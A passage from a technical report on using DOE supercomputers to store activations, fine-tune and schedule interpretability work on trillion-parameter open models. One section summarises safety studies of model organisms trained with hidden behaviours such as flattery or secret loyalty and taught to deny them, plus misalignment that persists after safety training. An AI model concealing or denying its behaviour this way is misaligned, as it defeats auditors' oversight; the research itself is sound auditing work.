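The main objection to DAOS is its reliability. ALCF classes it as a test system and says it will eventually delete the data, after warning users, when it changes the configuration. ALCF's *Aurora DAOS Cluster Available* announced that the user cluster had moved to new servers after a June outage and that none of the users' earlier data was available. ALCF's *DAOS Cluster Upgraded and Available for Use* repeated that DAOS is not a production resource. Lockwood's *Distributed Asynchronous Object Storage* notes, in a 2026 list of missing features, that the software can't enlarge an existing storage pool, so a group should request enough space from the start. DAOS is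 best for a fast working copy of activations that the group also keeps on Flare or tape.

### Temporary storage on El Capitan

El Capitan has a Lustre file system called Merced, and the smaller Tuolumne has one called Yuba, according to LLNL. Both machines also have storage units called Rabbits, which contain 16 flash drives each and connect directly to nearby compute nodes. By default, each node gets about 200 GB of this storage, enough for 14 million of Kimi's vectors, and the system erases it when the job's allocation ends. It can therefore serve as a training pool but not as a place to keep the collected activations. LLNL offers larger Rabbit allocations to users who are willing to test them.

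### Store, stream or recompute

A group can avoid most of the storage by streaming, which means training the SAE while the language model produces the activations. Streaming still needs a pool in memory to mix the tokens, and the model has to run again for every SAE the group later decides to train. The node-hours below are the earlier Frontier estimates at 10 per cent of peak, for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on 3 billion tokens.

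| Approach | Disk space | Node-hours for another dictionary later |
|---|---|---|
| Store one layer | 33–43 TB | about 60, for the same layer |
| Store all layers | 2.0–2.6 PB | about 60, for any layer |
| Stream and store nothing | almost none | about 410 |
| Keep a rolling buffer | whatever the quota allows | about 410 |
| Keep only the tokens and recompute | about 12 GB | about 410 |

Streaming makes sense when a group knows in advance which dictionaries it wants. It can train SAEs for all 61 layers during a single run of the model, which avoids storing 2.6 PB and takes no more computing than storing the activations and training later. But the group may discover a mistake in the training settings only after the activations are gone. If the activations had been stored, it could correct the mistake in about 60 node-hours per SAE without running the model again.

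A rolling buffer is a compromise in which the group harvests activations for a portion of the tokens, trains the SAEs on them, deletes them and harvests the next portion. One 50 TB area on Orion holds activations from all 61 layers for 57 million tokens, so 3 billion tokens would take 53 rounds. The model and the SAEs don't have to run at the same time, and the group can repeat a failed round, but it would have to recompute an earlier portion to use it again.

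Those 57 million tokens would also be enough for a good pilot study, since Ghosh and colleagues needed only 25 million for good reconstructions on much smaller models. The group could train small SAEs on every layer, choose the most useful one, and then store activations for 3 billion tokens from that layer alone. Both stages would fit within Frontier's default quota if the group deleted the pilot data before collecting the main dataset. This approach wouldn't work for a cross-layer transcoder, which needs activations from every layer for the same tokens.

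Storing 8 bits per value instead of 16 would halve the space, but an 8-bit integer format with one scale per vector would work badly in models with the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied. If the largest entry is 1,000 times a typical one, the typical entry rounds to zero. FP8 is safer because its rounding error is proportional to each entry's size, at most about 6 per cent for normal values. A group should still compare the active latents from both formats on a few million tokens before discarding the BF16 originals.

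Google DeepMind calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than generating them again. This depends heavily on the price of disks. At $20 per terabyte per month, commercial storage for Goodfire's 33 TB would cost $660 a month. Within four months, the total would exceed the estimated $1,000 to $2,400 for renting GPUs to repeat the harvest. DOE limits storage by quota and doesn't deduct it from a project's node-hours, so a group using its machines should normally keep a harvest for as long as it expects to train more dictionaries.

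Once active work has ended, recomputing the activations is better than storing them. The group needs to keep only the token numbers, the exact model files and the software settings. At four bytes each, the token numbers take up 12 GB. A later run may not reproduce every activation exactly, so the group should also keep a small sample of the originals for comparison.

### Moving and publishing a harvest

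DOE facilities use Globus, a service for large file transfers, to exchange data with other institutions. At an assumed 1 GB per second, compressed activations from one layer of Kimi would take about nine hours to transfer, and uncompressed activations from all 61 layers would take a month. Many university connections are slower, and the receiving institution also needs storage for the data. OLCF allows each user three active transfers at a time and recommends a few large transfers over many small ones, which is another reason to use large shards.

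Publishing the data is harder than moving it once. Outside researchers can use one work area on Orion, but only if they have accounts on the system, and the 90-day deletion rule applies there too. OLCF's public web directories hold 5 GB. Argonne is better equipped because ALCF offers project space that it can share with the wider research community through Globus. The default is 1 TB for two years, so the activations from a full layer of Kimi would again need an exception.

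ALCF forbids users to store personally identifiable information without approval, which could rule out collecting activations from real chatbot conversations. Storing the activations without the text doesn't fully solve this, since activations can reveal a good deal about the words that produced them.

In most cases, a group should publish the trained dictionary instead, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope. An SAE for Kimi with 131,072 latents takes about 3.8 GB in BF16. The group could also publish a sample of 10 million activations (143 GB) and, if the licences of the texts allow it, the token list (12 GB). Other researchers could then test the dictionary on the sample and regenerate the remaining activations if they have access to enough GPUs.

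## Can the machines fine-tune these models for safety experiments?

Frontier and Aurora have enough memory and speed to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model, that is, to train it further on new examples. Updating every parameter would take more than 30 Frontier nodes, but training only small added matrices could work on about five. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, is much harder because the model must also generate text quickly.

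### Why safety researchers train the models they study

An interpretability tool is hard to grade on an ordinary model because nobody knows what the tool should find. Researchers can instead test it on a model organism, which is a copy of the model with a planted flaw, and check whether the tool finds that flaw.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some models learned the behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour.

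An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Goodfire's SAE for layer 50 helped little on any group of models. Tools that read or edit activations helped more on some models trained on documents, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.

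These results may depend as much on the training as on the tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easily a planted behaviour can be interpreted, and that few trends hold across behaviours, tools and models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A group working on Kimi should therefore plant the same behaviour in several ways before drawing conclusions about a tool.

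Researchers also compare a model before and after training, a practice called model diffing. One method uses a crosscoder, an SAE that reads the activations of both versions and gives each latent one direction per version. A latent with a direction only in the tuned model may represent something the training added. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that the sparsity penalty can erase a latent's direction in the original model even when that model uses the concept. The improved version in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found relevant latents in all ten test models, compared with six for the best older method.

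*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations from models with 8 billion to 20 billion parameters. Collecting the same number of pairs from two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking at a tenth of peak speed would take about 23 Frontier node-hours, and training a crosscoder with 131,072 latents would take about four more. It is unknown whether the method works on a model of that size.

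A third use of fine-tuning is to test whether safety training lasts. In one experiment, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then trained it on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. Misaligned answers became rarer in the standard test but persisted when the prompt set up a coding context, even after the most training. The researchers used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, and judged only the model's answers. An interpretability group could also examine what remained inside the model.

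Fine-tuning can itself be a test for hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) treats fast learning of a behaviour as a sign that the model already had it. It also cites Lee and colleagues, who found that a few training steps brought back behaviour that earlier training had supposedly removed.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Running a model in BF16 takes two bytes per parameter. Training all its parameters with Adam takes about 16, as it does for an SAE:

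- 2 bytes for the BF16 weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which states how a change in the weight would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

The master copy is necessary because training changes weights in tiny steps. BF16 has only 128 steps between 1 and 2, so if a weight of 1 grew by 0.001, BF16 would round it back to 1. The 32-bit copy stores these small changes so that they can add up.

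| Model | Memory for full training | Frontier nodes, at least | Aurora nodes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 45 TB | 88 | 59 |
| Exactly 1 trillion parameters | 16 TB | 32 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 TB | 13 | 9 |

These counts assume that the software divides everything among the GPUs without duplicates. They also exclude memory for the forward pass's activations, which the backward pass needs, so a real run would need more nodes. For Kimi K2 Thinking, 40 Frontier nodes would be a sensible start.

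The Llama figure is consistent with the one published example, in which Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16 Frontier nodes with a total of 8.2 TB of GPU memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, this would leave about 13 GB on each of the 128 GPUs for activations and other data.

This appears to be the only published fine-tuning of a model above 400 billion parameters on a DOE machine. It lasted 100 steps of 128 texts each, or about 26 million tokens if each text had 2,048 tokens. The team also tested a remedy for memorisation called Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training error so that the model never learns to reproduce them. Memorisation fell to about the level measured on articles the model had not trained on, apart from a small rise in the 405-billion-parameter model. The study compared how two ways of training a very large model affected a privacy risk, which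 is close to what a safety group would want to do.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. One matrix in a Kimi expert has 7,168 × 2,048 entries, or 14.7 million. At rank 8, its adapter has 8 × (7,168 + 2,048) entries, or about 74,000, which is half a per cent of the original number.

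Rank-8 adapters for all of Kimi K2 Thinking's experts would have about 5.1 billion parameters. Training them would take 82 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 16 TB for training the full model. The model's original weights stay fixed and need no gradients or running averages, so the BF16 model and its adapters fit on the same five Frontier nodes or four Aurora nodes as the model alone. The five Frontier nodes would have about 430 GB left for activations. With packed INT4 weights, two Frontier nodes could be enough, but the software would have to unpack the weights in the backward pass as well as the forward pass.

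LoRA also takes only about two-thirds as much computation as full training. Full training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two for the forward pass, two to pass the error back through the layer and two to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so they don't need the last two. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to the method, also gives a figure of about 67 per cent.

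The main evidence on how well LoRA works comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. In its tests on Llama and Qwen models, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, as long as the adapters covered the feed-forward layers, including the experts. Adapters on attention alone did clearly worse. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapters' capacity, and in some cases when batches were large.

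Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can perform equally well but still differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the main directions of the trained weight matrices and found very different structures. This is a serious concern for interpretability, because a tool might detect traces of the adapter rather than the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters for all their models, so their results don't settle whether this happens. A group could test it on a DOE machine by planting the same behaviour once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, then running the same tools on both models.

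### Experts, routers and compressed weights

MoE models are harder to fine-tune than dense ones. Each Kimi expert processes one token in 48 on average, or about 125,000 tokens from a dataset of 6 million. On a narrow dataset, such as chats about a single topic, the model may route most tokens to a few experts and almost none to the rest, which then learn little. If the experts are on different GPUs, GPUs with less work also have to wait for those with the busiest experts.

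During the original training, developers usually add a penalty or adjust the router's scores so that the experts are used evenly. Doing the same during fine-tuning could push tokens away from the experts that handle them best. For a small safety experiment, it is probably better to leave the router fixed and accept some imbalance.

Fine-tuning can change which experts a fixed router selects, because training alters the vectors the router receives. Activations may then differ before and after fine-tuning because different experts were used, rather than because of new content in the weights. As with converted weights and steering, it helps to count how often the selected experts differ and to repeat the run with the original selections.

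Compressed weights cause another problem. Moonshot AI kept full-precision weights while it trained Kimi K2 Thinking, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, but the released model has INT4 experts. A group can expand these to BF16 and fine-tune them, but converting the result back to INT4 can erase small changes. With a scale of 0.01, a weight that training raises from 0.030 to 0.033 is rounded back to 0.030, and the planted behaviour could weaken or disappear. Keeping the adapters separate in 16 bits avoids this. Otherwise the group has to simulate the rounding during training, as Moonshot AI did.

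### What one supervised run would cost

The table gives estimates for training on 100 million tokens. They assume 5 per cent of peak speed for Kimi K2 Thinking, as in Yuan and colleagues' MoE training on Frontier, and 30 per cent for Llama, which is dense.

| Run | Operations | Frontier node-hours | Aurora node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, all parameters | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 70 | 21 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, LoRA | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 46 | 14 |
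| Llama 3.1 405B, all parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 150 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, LoRA | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 98 | 30 |

The node-hour estimates for Aurora may be too low. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained there, lists a BF16 peak of 458 teraflops per GPU, not the roughly 830 assumed here. At that peak, the runs would take about 1.8 times as many node-hours.

Llama needs less memory than Kimi but more computation, because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. The LoRA run on Kimi would take about nine hours on five Frontier nodes, so the limit on job length matters. Full training on 40 nodes would take less than two hours, plus the time to load the model.

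Small batches could slow the runs. Sheshadri and colleagues used batches of eight examples. If eight examples passed one by one through five nodes, each holding a fifth of the layers, every node would be idle for about a third of the time. Larger batches would reduce this idle time, but LoRA sometimes learns less well from them.

Training 56 Kimi variants with LoRA, each on 20 million tokens, would take about 520 node-hours in total on Frontier. The adapters would take up less than 1 TB in BF16, while 56 complete models would take up 115 TB, more than twice the default quota of one Frontier work area.

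For a single variant, renting GPUs is easier. If NVIDIA H100s also ran at 5 per cent of peak, the LoRA run on Kimi would take about 70 GPU-hours, or $140 to $360 at $2 to $5 per GPU-hour. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a fine-tuning test on the similar Kimi K2.5 that cost less than $500 in computing. But software can be an obstacle on any hardware. In a Hacker News discussion that addiefoote8 started, a developer of training software for Kimi K2 Thinking called the open-source tools for large models "surprisingly pretty abysmal".

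### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Some safety experiments need reinforcement learning because researchers can't easily write examples of the behaviour they want. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test how dangerous the model could become (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version on biological threat tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges. Both remained less capable than OpenAI's o3, though the biology version may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of Kimi's total.

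In each round, an inference server generates answers (rollouts), and a training program then adjusts the model according to their scores. The two programs often split the model across the GPUs differently, so the software must rearrange or copy the weights between phases. With LoRA, the server needs only the new adapters, about 10 GB for Kimi, rather than 2 TB of weights.

The adapters can also be very small. Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full training in its mathematics experiments. It attributes this to each answer's score carrying about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters.

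Generating the answers takes longer than training. If Kimi writes 4,000 tokens for each of the 320,000 answers, it must generate 1.3 billion tokens in total. This takes about 670 node-hours if five Frontier nodes generate 1,280 answers at once and read weights at a third of peak memory speed. Training with LoRA at 5 per cent of peak compute speed adds about 600 node-hours. The generation estimate is optimistic because it assumes a well-tuned inference server, which may not exist for Frontier's older GPUs.

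Long answers slow generation further. If one answer runs to 20,000 tokens after the others have stopped at 4,000, generation takes at least another four minutes at the same memory speed, with four of the five nodes idle at any moment. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that avoids such waits by keeping several versions of the model in use. The system generated answers up to 6.2 times faster while training an MoE model of about 500 billion parameters, but it ran on thousands of accelerators with purpose-built software.

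MoE models add another source of instability. The server and the training program round numbers differently, so they may send the same token to different experts. If the server used experts 12 and 40 but the training program uses 12 and 97, the update changes expert 97 based on an answer generated without it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main cause of instability and proposes saving the server's expert choices and reusing them in training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) offers this feature through SGLang, which probably won't run on Frontier or Aurora. *Miles v0.1* also warns that the fix may help little when generation and training overlap, because other mismatches remain.

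Aurora is a better candidate than Frontier because Argonne maintains a vLLM build for it, but there seems to be no published reinforcement learning run on a model above 400 billion parameters on either machine. A group that needs such a run could train the adapters on rented NVIDIA GPUs, then move only the adapters to Frontier or Aurora for the interpretability work.

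## Do batch queues suit research that proceeds by trial and error?

To use GPUs on Frontier and Aurora, researchers submit a job specifying how many nodes they want and for how long, and a program called the scheduler determines when it starts. This suits activation harvesting and dictionary training, which can run unattended overnight. It works poorly for inspecting prompts, fixing hooks and choosing steering strengths, because each result determines the next experiment and every new session may mean another wait. Both machines have queues for small jobs that ease the problem, and a group can do part of the work elsewhere.

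### How a scheduler fills the machine

The simplest scheduling rule is first come, first served, but it wastes nodes. Suppose that at noon, one job is using 60 of a machine's 100 nodes and will finish at 3 p.m. If the next job in line needs all 100, the other 40 nodes sit idle for three hours.

Schedulers backfill, which means they start smaller jobs early if this won't delay a large job that is waiting. If the large job is due to start at 2 p.m., a five-node job with a two-hour limit can start at noon. One with a four-hour limit has to wait, even if it would finish in an hour, because the scheduler uses only the limit to predict when a job will end. A group with small jobs therefore has a better chance of starting early if it requests as little time as it safely can.

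Most users request more time than their jobs need, which makes start times hard to predict. *Are We There Yet?*, a paper on forecasting queue waits, explains that schedulers' forecasts are often quite inaccurate because they rely on users' estimates. Argonne's scheduler forecasts start times only for the next few jobs it expects to run, according to ALCF's *Running Jobs using PBS*.

### Why large jobs go first

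Backfilling favours small jobs because they can start whenever a few nodes become free. To start a job on 6,000 nodes, the scheduler has to hold nodes back until enough are free. Otherwise, small jobs would keep taking them and the large job might never start.

DOE also requires its leadership facilities to devote much of their machines' time to such jobs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility cites this requirement when it asks users to run jobs as large as their code allows. The policy is older than Frontier, since *Scheduling Policy*, an archived page from Oak Ridge's computing centre (NCCS), justifies it in nearly the same words. The facility also has to account for the results, and *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) breaks down Frontier's use by job size for DOE.

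The facilities have good reason to favor large jobs. Very few machines can run a simulation on 6,000 nodes, while many clusters can run a job on five. If small jobs filled Frontier, hardly anyone would use the fast network that DOE paid for to connect its thousands of nodes.

An interpretability group could reply that node count is a poor measure of how much a project needs the machine. Kimi K2 Thinking is large enough to need five Frontier nodes in BF16, and many universities have no cluster that can hold it. More nodes wouldn't help a researcher who wants to look at one prompt, change a hook and look again, but a ten-hour wait before each ten-minute test would take up their working day.

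Of the 860 users who responded to OLCF's 2024 survey, 95 per cent were satisfied with the facility, and about three quarters used Frontier. But they were rating the facility overall, not its queues specifically, and people whose work needs constant interaction may never have applied for access.

### Frontier's queues

Frontier's main queue, called batch, sorts jobs by size. A job's priority rises as it waits, and the largest jobs start with a higher priority.

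| Nodes | Longest wall time | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645–9,472 | 12 hours | 8 days |
| 1,882–5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 184–1,881 | 12 hours | none |
| 92–183 | 6 hours | none |
| 1–91 | 2 hours | none |

A 6,000-node job submitted today therefore has the same priority as a five-node job that has waited eight days. Each user can have up to 100 jobs in the queue, but only four can compete for nodes at once.

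The two-hour limit is a bigger problem for interpretability than the head start. A group can sometimes avoid it by requesting more nodes. Eighteen copies of Kimi K2 Thinking take 90 nodes and can run for at most two hours, but adding one more copy brings the job to 95 nodes and raises the limit to six hours.

Frontier also has an extended queue for jobs of up to 64 nodes and 24 hours. Each user can have one job running there and one eligible to start. For testing, users can mark a job as debug, which gives it priority over other jobs of its size for up to two hours. Each user can have only one debug job at a time, running or waiting, and the facility forbids using debug for production work or chains of jobs.

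### Aurora's queues

ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* lists the current queues. Users submit production jobs to a queue called prod, which sorts them into small, medium and large.

| Queue | Nodes | Longest wall time | Limit on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| debug | 1–2 | 1 hour | 1 per user |
| debug-scaling | 2–256 | 1 hour | 1 per user |
| prod, small | 256–1,024 | 12 hours | 10 per project running or gaining priority |
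| prod, medium | 1,025–1,999 | 18 hours | 10 per project running or gaining priority |
| prod, large | 2,000–10,624 | 24 hours | 10 per project running or gaining priority |
| capacity | 1–16 | 7 days | 2 running per user, 5 including those waiting |

The capacity queue is the most useful queue on either machine for interpretability. One job can use 16 nodes for a week, or 2,688 node-hours, which is about 24 times the estimated node-hours needed to harvest 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking on Aurora.

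The capacity queue's weakness is that all its jobs together can use at most 512 nodes, about 5 per cent of Aurora. Sixteen users with two full-size jobs each would fill it, possibly for days.

Any week-long job also includes a Monday, and ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* sets aside some Mondays for maintenance. In October 2026, for example, ALCF announced maintenance for Monday the 19th and Tuesday the 20th. The scheduler won't start a job that would overlap with maintenance, so a four-day job submitted after the maintenance may be easier to place than a seven-day one.

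Outside the capacity queue, the rules favour large jobs much as Frontier's do. Priority depends on the number of nodes, the time requested, the programme that granted the project its hours, and whether the project has hours left. Shorter jobs gain priority faster. At the start of most weeks, ALCF also holds a Big Run Day, when it promotes very large jobs that users submitted by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

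These rules have changed several times. Until 30 September 2025, Aurora had a production queue for jobs of 1 to 512 nodes, according to ALCF's *Minimum Node Size Extended for Aurora Tiny Queues*, so a harvest on ten nodes would have been an ordinary production job. ALCF opened the large queue to all users and encouraged large jobs in *Changes to Aurora Queue Policy*. The latest change to the size limits appears to be in *Minimum Job Size of Aurora Large Queues to Increase June 19*, which raised the large queue's minimum from 1,920 to 2,000 nodes in 2026. A group should check the table again before planning a study.

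### How long do jobs wait?

Neither facility seems to publish average waiting times by job size. The best data for estimating them is a public file from ALCF (2026) of Aurora's job records from 1 January to 16 July 2026. If the file includes each job's submission and start times, a group could compare waits for 4, 16 and 256 nodes before choosing a machine.

The few published examples of queue waits come from other computers. Sample scheduler output in ALCF's instructions shows two jobs on Argonne's Polaris in November 2022. One waited almost seven days and the other just over ten hours. Two jobs are too few to establish an average, but they show that waits on the same machine can vary widely in the same week.

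Long waits are normal on busy machines. Polaris was in use 94.7 per cent of the time in 2024, according to ALCF (2025), so few nodes were free when a new job arrived. Reservations can also leave fewer nodes for other users. ALCF's *Recurring 8200 Node Reservation on Aurora Next Week* (2025) announced that the facility would set aside 8,200 nodes from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on five days that October, for debugging and large runs. That left at most 1,336 nodes for the production and debug queues during working hours.

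Splitting a study into many identical jobs may not help. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) examined job records from Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. Jobs later in a batch tended to wait longer, and the correlation between position and wait exceeded 0.8 for more than 40 per cent of jobs. Frontier's limit of four competing jobs per user probably has a similar effect.

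### One week with Kimi K2 Thinking

In the example week below, a model with BF16 weights runs on five Frontier nodes or four Aurora nodes. Each node is assumed to read its share of the weights at 1 GB per second, which takes about seven minutes on Frontier and nine on Aurora. Starting the software brings the total delay to 10 to 15 minutes. Frontier's network connection could in principle deliver a node's share in four seconds, so better loading code could save most of the loading time.

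| Step | Aurora | Frontier | Lost to loading weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a few prompts | debug-scaling, 4 nodes, 1 hour | debug, 5 nodes, 2 hours | 10–15 minutes |
| Fix a bug and repeat | same | same | 10–15 minutes per restart |
| Harvest 3 billion activations | capacity, 12 nodes, about 9 hours | extended, 50 nodes, about 7 hours | 10–15 minutes |
| Train four dictionaries | capacity, 16 nodes, about 5 hours | extended, 32 nodes, about 8 hours | none |
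| Steer interactively | debug-scaling for a test, capacity for longer work | extended, 5 nodes, up to 24 hours | 10–15 minutes |

The times for harvesting and training assume 10 per cent of peak speed. Each dictionary has 131,072 latents and sees 3 billion activations.

#### Monday and Tuesday: prompts and a bug

Aurora's ordinary debug queue is too small for the BF16 model because it allows only two nodes. Two nodes could hold the packed INT4 version if the software supported it. In the debug-scaling queue, loading takes up to a quarter of the one-hour session. When the hour ends, the scheduler stops the job, which clears the model from GPU memory. Researchers then have to queue again and reload the weights before they can continue.

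Suppose a hook reads vectors before the GPUs have merged their results, so the saved vectors don't match the expected ones. The fix takes one line of code, but testing it requires restarting the program. The researchers can restart within the same session if time remains. They can't queue a second debug session in advance, because both machines allow only one per user.

Much of this debugging doesn't need the whole model, because a copy with just the first few layers produces the same values at those layers. Four of Kimi's MoE layers take about 140 GB in BF16 and fit on one node, which can load them in a little over two minutes. The group needs the full model only to check that the layers pass data correctly between nodes.

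#### Wednesday night: the harvest

Goodfire used ten nodes for its harvest. The same job would take about 11 hours on ten Aurora nodes. The prod queue requires at least 256 nodes, but the job fits easily in the capacity queue, which has a seven-day limit. With BF16 weights, 12 nodes are a better choice because they hold exactly three copies of the model. If Aurora's BF16 peak is as low as the figure in the *AERIS* paper, 12 nodes would need about 17 hours.

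The group could instead run 64 copies of the model on 256 nodes through the prod queue. The harvest would then take about 26 minutes and use 110 node-hours, but loading the copies would take another 12 minutes and add about 50 node-hours.

On Frontier, a seven-hour job on 50 nodes exceeds the main queue's two-hour limit and belongs in the extended queue. The same work on ten nodes would take 35 hours, which is too long for the extended queue, so the group would have to split it into two jobs.

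If a harvest hits its time limit, the files it has already finished are safe. A copy of the model running on five Frontier nodes at a tenth of peak speed fills a 16 GB file roughly every minute and a half, so the group loses very little work, provided the program records which texts it has finished.

#### Thursday: the dictionaries

Because the language model isn't running, there are no large weights to load. Frontier's extended queue runs only one job per user at a time, so the group should train all four SAEs in a single 32-node job, with eight nodes for each SAE. On Aurora, each SAE would use four nodes.

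Here the time limit can do more damage. Without a checkpoint, stopping an SAE after seven of its eight hours would waste all seven.

#### Friday: steering

A test of whether steering works at all could use a debug session. Frontier bans production work in debug jobs, which probably rules out the experiments for a paper, so these belong in the batch or extended queue. A two-hour job on five nodes uses only 10 node-hours, even if the GPUs are idle for most of that time while the researcher reads the output. However, the job might start at 3 a.m., when the researcher is unlikely to be available.

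The work fits into five days, but the group has to wait in the queue at least five times. If each job waited ten hours, like the faster Polaris job, the waits would add about two days. If each waited a week, the study would take about six weeks.

### Checkpoints and bundles

Checkpoints let a long training run continue across several jobs. An SAE with 131,072 latents and its training state take up about 30 GB, which a program can write in half a minute at 1 GB per second. Saving every half hour would slow training by less than 2 per cent. On Frontier, users can set the scheduler to send a job a signal five minutes before its time limit, but the group's program has to catch the signal and save its state. The checkpoint should also include the position in the shuffled data, or the resumed run will repeat some activations and skip others.

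Regular checkpoints also protect against node failures, which occur without a signal. ALCF warns Aurora's users to expect such failures. Checkpoints don't shorten queue waits, though, so they help little with interactive work.

Bundling means running many small experiments inside one large job. With four Aurora nodes per experiment, 64 steering experiments fill the 256 nodes that the prod queue requires. The group could vary the layer, latent and strength across experiments and wait in the queue once instead of 64 times.

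Existing software can run many tasks without queueing for each one. *A Performance Analysis of Task Scheduling for UQ Workflows on HPC Systems* (2025) compared separate jobs under Slurm, the scheduler that Frontier uses, with HyperQueue, a tool that requests one block of nodes and hands out tasks within it. Once HyperQueue had its nodes, it started each task within milliseconds. In the most favourable test, it was about three times as fast as Slurm.

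But the facility charges for every node until the whole job ends. If 63 of the 64 experiments took an hour and the last took three, the job would use 768 node-hours, about two thirds of them idle. A bug in the shared code would also spoil all 64 results. Bundling works best once the group knows which experiments it wants to run, and early in a study it often doesn't.

### Reservations and models that stay loaded

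A reservation guarantees nodes at a chosen time. Reserving five Frontier nodes for eight hours a day over a working week would use 200 node-hours, less than one harvest at a tenth of peak speed. The whole period counts against the project's allocation, even if the project uses only part of it. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility cancels a reservation if more than half of the reserved nodes are idle for over 30 minutes, so a group would need to keep a job running while reading its results.

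The facility intends reservations for cases such as live demonstrations. It tells users who only need quick results to request higher priority instead, which is probably the better option for a few days of steering. At Argonne, users must request a reservation at least five business days ahead, so it can't help them fix a bug the day they find it.

Keeping a model loaded between experiments would remove most of the waiting. ALCF's inference service does this, but it returns only text. On Aurora, a group could run its own server in a capacity job and send it experiments all week. Four nodes for seven days would use 672 node-hours, about six times as much as the harvest. The group should first ask ALCF whether it accepts a job that is often idle. On Frontier, the extended queue would allow the same setup for 24 hours at a time, using 120 node-hours a day.

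*Update on Argonne Leadership Computing Facility* (Martin, 2024) also describes an on-demand queue on Polaris for scientists who need to analyse data while an experiment is running. When they don't need the nodes, other users can run jobs there that the scheduler may interrupt. Researchers steering a model also need quick responses, but Argonne built the queue for laboratory experiments, and an interpretability group would have to ask for access.

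### Developing elsewhere first

A group can also do the trial and error on another machine, such as Polaris. Polaris has queues too, but their length seems to vary. In December 2025, ALCF urged users to submit jobs there while waits were shorter.

Renting GPUs is more predictable. Sixteen NVIDIA H100s can hold Kimi's packed weights, and at $2 to $5 per GPU-hour they would cost about $1,300 to $3,200 for a 40-hour week. The group could debug its hooks on the rented GPUs, collect activations and train the dictionary on Frontier or Aurora, and return to the rented GPUs for steering. Only the 3.8 GB trained dictionary has to be copied back, which takes a few minutes.

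This division is less appealing if the group has to port its code to AMD or Intel GPUs just for the harvest. Some bugs also appear only on those GPUs or when the model spans several nodes, so the group would still need a few debug sessions on the DOE machine before starting an overnight run.

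## Which allocation programme would take an interpretability project?

A group needs an allocation, which is a budget of node-hours for one project, before it can run jobs on Frontier or Aurora. Most interpretability studies would fit best in director's discretionary time, which each facility awards throughout the year. Most of the remaining time goes to projects chosen in two annual competitions. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is meant for projects more than a thousand times the size of a one-layer study. ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) favours work close to DOE's mission.

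In *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar explain how the three channels share the machines. Berrill manages INCITE. The ALCC details come from insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

| | INCITE | ALCC | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of allocatable time | up to 60% | 10–30% | about 10% |
| Machines | Frontier, Aurora | Frontier, Aurora, Polaris, Perlmutter | each facility's own |
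| Expected award | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | no minimum in the call | up to thousands of node-hours |
| Applications | April to mid-June | call issued in November | any time |
| Work begins | early the next year | the next summer | after approval |
| Length | 1–3 years | 1–3 years | agreed with the facility |

### How INCITE chooses

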